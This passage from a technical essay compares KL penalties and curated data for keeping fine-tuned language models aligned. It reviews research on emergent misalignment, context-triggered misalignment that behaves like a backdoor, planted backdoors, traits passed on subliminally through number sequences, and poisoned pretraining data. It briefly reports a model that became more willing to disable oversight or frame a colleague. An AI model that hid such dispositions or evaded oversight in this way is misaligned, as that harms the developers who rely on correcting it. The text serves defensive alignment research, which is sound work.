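The clean model penalises the same lapse eight times as heavily as the supervised loss does, because the supervised loss depends only on how much probability has left the good responses, not on where it has gone. Moving 1% of the probability away from the good responses adds 0.010 nats to the loss, whether it goes to a clumsy rephrasing or to a planted security flaw.

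A mistaken reward shows the difference more clearly. If the bad response outscores the good one by $\Delta$, the best policy under the untransformed supervised loss gives it zero probability up to $\Delta=\beta$, and $1-\beta/\Delta$ beyond that. At $\beta=0.1$, the two anchors lead to these probabilities for the bad response:

| Reward advantage of the bad response | Curated data | Clean reference model |
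|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.0007% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.015% |
| 1 | 90% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 95% | 99.8% |

Curated data are better at keeping good responses than at excluding bad ones. They work well against a disposition that the reward ignores, but a modest error in the reward outweighs their effect. A clean reference model withstands much larger errors, but beyond that point it fails almost completely. In the last row, the good response keeps a probability of 5% under the data loss and 0.2% under the reference, because forward KL grows without limit as the probability of a response covered by the data approaches zero.

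A policy can also spread beyond its data by accident. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) gives an example from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded behaviour. In a test where the recorded actions formed two separate clusters, a policy under forward KL covered both clusters but also often chose actions that belonged to neither. The effect should be weaker in large language models, which can represent separate clusters far more easily.

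Training can directly exclude a response only if it includes an example of that response marked as bad. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model review its own answers during fine-tuning and used those it judged unethical as the rejected responses in DPO pairs. Trying to steer the model with a supervised loss alone, without rejected answers, did not work. The DPO method also failed to correct a model with a planted backdoor until the trigger was active, as the coverage condition would predict. The study was small, and it offers little to a developer who distrusts the model being trained, because the judge and the reference were both frozen copies of that model.

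### How fresh data displace an old behaviour

Enough training on supervised data can still displace a behaviour that the data never show. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a model that mixes an old behaviour, with share $b$, and a new one, with share $1-b$. If the two never produce the same output and the data show only the new one, the supervised loss is $-\log(1-b)$ plus a constant. This loss falls as $b$ falls and is lowest when $b$ is zero. They study this as a problem because developers usually want to keep old skills, but it is an advantage for a developer who distrusts the starting model.

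Two details limit that advantage. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the data shows the old behaviour, the optimum keeps the same fraction, so a curator who leaves 1% bad examples in the data teaches the model to misbehave 1% of the time. Progress also slows as the behaviour becomes rare, because nothing in the data singles it out. If training adjusts the log-odds of the old behaviour, its share $b$ shrinks at a rate of $b^2(1-b)$, so cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as much training as cutting it from 10% to 1%.

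### Five defences against emergent misalignment

The most direct comparison of a data anchor with a reference model concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. It might praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. This is a risk for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, since a customer could cause it by accident.

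Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared five ways to prevent it during fine-tuning:

- **KL penalty.** The loss includes the divergence from the original model, with a weight of 0.1.
- **Feature distance.** The loss penalises changes in the model's internal activations.
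- **Persona vectors.** The training software adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights need not move that way to fit the data.
- **Inoculation prompting.** During training only, an instruction tells the model to be evil, which gives it an explanation for the bad examples.
- **Interleaving.** The developer mixes harmless instructions and answers into the harmful data.

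The best version of interleaving, called Interleaving++, chooses its examples carefully. Kaczér and colleagues first made several misaligned models, none of them trained on the dataset under test. For each candidate answer they measured the average loss per token under these models, $L_{\text{mis}}$, and under the aligned original, $L_{\text{al}}$, and ranked the answers by

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}}+\varepsilon}$$

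where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A high score marks an answer that an aligned model finds natural and a misaligned one does not. Many top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers removed those. The chosen examples added only 5% to the training data.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on four harmful datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers to general questions for alignment and coherence. The table shows the percentage of misaligned and incoherent answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of its answers were misaligned and 1.08% were incoherent.

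| Harmful dataset | Misaligned, no defence | Misaligned, KL | Misaligned, Interleaving++ | Incoherent, no defence | Incoherent, KL | Incoherent, Interleaving++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 18.99 | 0.62 | 13.06 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 2.25 | 15.02 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 11.21 | 0.54 | 10.62 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.26 | 19.38 | 1.79 | 14.94 |

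Interleaving++ left slightly less misalignment than the KL penalty, but far more incoherence. Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper gives both 2.21% and 2.96% for the same KL setting on legal advice, so the smaller gaps in misalignment are weak evidence of a real difference. The gap in coherence is too large and too consistent to be noise. Careful data selection helped, since with 20% of randomly chosen data, incoherence on the legal dataset rose to 33%, worse than with no defence.

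Persona vectors did about as well as Interleaving++ and kept answers more coherent. Inoculation prompting helped only modestly at this size, and the penalty on feature distance had almost no effect.

On the larger model, Interleaving++ with 5% extra data did worse than the KL penalty on three of the four datasets. It left 0.3% to 7.9% of answers misaligned and 5% to 11% incoherent, while the KL penalty left 0% to 5.8% misaligned and none incoherent. With 50% extra data, Interleaving++ reduced misalignment to below 0.5% on every dataset.

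### When closeness to the original blocks learning

Kaczér and colleagues still judge Interleaving++ the best method overall, because the KL penalty can stop a model from learning its task. They tested this on arithmetic problems with redefined symbols, where a plus sign might stand for multiplication. On the three versions with changed symbols, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%, and Interleaving++ reached 33% to 38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. The original model gives high probability to answers that use the usual meaning of a plus sign, and the penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to those probabilities.

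The task is artificial, and the same problem did not appear in a more realistic one. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the KL penalty scored 44.6%, ordinary fine-tuning 41.6% and Interleaving++ 40.3%. A KL penalty therefore seems to prevent a model from learning tasks that contradict the reference model's confident predictions, but not every task that is new to the reference model.

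They also tested reinforcement learning on the GSM8K maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Here they used plain interleaving with randomly chosen examples, alternating between batches of reinforcement learning and supervised training. Each figure is an average of three runs, scored on 100 problems.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 90.7% |
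| KL penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 87.7% |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.3$ | 78.3% |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 61.3% |
| Plain interleaving, 5% | 91.3% |
| Plain interleaving, 20% | 93.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| Persona vectors, weak | 66.0% |
| Persona vectors, strong | 38.3% |

The supervised batches did not interfere with learning, and the small gains over reinforcement learning alone are within the noise. Persona vectors were very effective in supervised training but ruined this run. The experiment measured only how well the model learned maths, so it does not show whether interleaving prevents misalignment in reinforcement learning.

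### Two limits for an untrusted model

Kaczér and colleagues say they presume the original model is aligned, and every defence they study is meant to preserve its good dispositions during fine-tuning on harmful data. The KL penalty did well because the original model was well behaved. A developer with an untrusted model has the opposite problem, so the results could easily reverse.

Interleaving++ also depends on the aligned model to choose its data. If that model has a planted bias toward some brand, the misaligned models probably share it because they are fine-tuned copies, so the loss difference in the score's numerator would barely reflect it. The denominator makes this slightly worse because, for the same difference, it favours answers the aligned model already rates as likely, which would include answers that share its bias. With a difference of 0.2, for example, an answer scores about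 0.4 if the aligned model's loss is 0.5, and 0.2 if that loss is 1. The candidate pool was also mostly synthetic, so its quality depends on the models that wrote it.

Curated data still requires less trust than a reference model. An untrusted reference model assigns a probability to everything the policy writes, while an untrusted selector can only choose among existing answers, and people can read those answers before training begins.

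### Harm that hides behind a context

A low rate of misalignment on general questions may also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversation. On the standard questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

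The models had learned from the harmless data to behave well in ordinary conversation, but they still behaved badly in contexts that resembled the insecure code. Mixing had turned a general fault into something like a backdoor with an unintended trigger. Such a trigger can be an ordinary topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained poison, all of them for fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

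Adding the good data afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of the questions in the coding format, though this was still about ten times its rate without the format. Similarly, in the backdoor experiments, later training on clean examples weakened a planted behaviour but didn't quite remove it.

These results matter for Interleaving++, which leaves the narrow behaviour intact by design. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it still gave misaligned responses to 53% of coding requests, compared with 26% under the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because a provider wants customers' fine-tuning to work, but a developer trying to limit a bad disposition would prefer the lower figure. Kaczér and colleagues' general questions also do not isolate prompts that resemble the harmful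 data, where conditional misalignment would be most likely to appear.

### Data in which the model describes itself

The content of the added examples seems to matter as well as their number. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried interleaving self-reports, which are the original model's answers to questions about itself. They suspected that emergent misalignment works by disrupting a model's sense of its own character. After harmful fine-tuning, many models answered "Who are you?" in dozens of inconsistent ways and could no longer tell their own writing from another model's.

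Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences caused emergent misalignment, although nothing in the dataset is harmful. Self-reports reduced this misalignment more than ordinary harmless instructions or inoculation prompting did. Combining self-reports with inoculation worked better than either alone, and also reduced the misalignment that prompts similar to the inoculation prompt could bring back. The main comparison used one model and one dataset. Self-reports worked less well against misalignment from insecure code, which had left GPT-4.1's description of itself largely intact.

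In the same study, Tagade and colleagues collected self-reports from the misaligned GPT-4.1 and trained the original model on them. The retrained model became slightly more misaligned overall than the model that wrote the self-reports, mostly in scenarios that tested whether it would disable oversight or frame a colleague. Self-reports from the original model had no such effect. Whether this kind of text protects or corrupts a model therefore depends on which model wrote it.

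### Text that carries more than it says

Reading the text may not reveal the problem. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a small version of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. A misaligned model passed on its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

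The transfer depended on a shared starting point. It generally failed when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why. Suppose both models begin with weights $\theta_0$, and some training moves the teacher to $\theta_0+\delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that turns a small change of weights into a change of outputs on some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, and one step of imitation, with learning rate $\eta$ and squared error, moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. The component of that step along the teacher's own change is proportional to

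$$\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\delta=\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

This is never negative, whatever the input. Training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers therefore moves its weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, and the student picks up some of the teacher's love of owls. If the student starts from different weights, its matrix is different and the argument no longer holds. The theorem covers small steps, so it explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

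The worst source of curated data for anchoring an untrusted model is a fine-tuned relative of that model, because its text can pass on biases that don't show in the words. Text from an unrelated model avoids this problem, but it can still pass on any bias that does show. Text written by people avoids both models' habits, but it costs more and carries the writers' own.

Text from the starting model is a special case. At first it teaches the policy nothing new, because the policy already produces such text. Once the policy begins to change, the loss pulls it back, exactly as a forward KL penalty towards the starting model would. Ye and colleagues used this kind of data to improve how an image model draws written words, and voters preferred the result to that of the reverse-KL method by 22 percentage points. Kaczér and colleagues found that harmless answers from the original model kept the 32-billion-parameter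 Qwen much more coherent than answers from elsewhere. Such data are good for stability, but training on them still uses the starting model as a reference.

### Filtering the pretraining data

All of these methods start from a network that may already carry a backdoor. A developer can instead curate earlier, by removing suspect text from the pretraining data before training a new model from scratch. This benefits the starting weights, the reference and any text the model later writes.

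O'Brien and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering can have lasting effects. They removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models kept their other skills, and they resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

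That experiment removed knowledge of a known subject. A hidden disposition is harder to filter out, because the developer has to recognise the text that would cause it. A keyword search or a classifier can find pages about pathogens, but a review that slightly overpraises one printer looks like any other review. The filter also has to be very thorough, since a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, whatever the size of the dataset. If a crawl contained a million bad pages, a filter that caught 99.9% of them would still leave a thousand.

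The effects of harmful pages that the filter misses may be hard to notice in the finished model. Dubiński and colleagues point out that harmful examples in real training data are always diluted with harmless ones, and such mixtures produced conditional misalignment in their experiments. A model trained on filtered data could therefore pass ordinary tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble the missed pages. A developer can check for this with test prompts built from the removed pages, which are the best available guide to what the missed ones look like.
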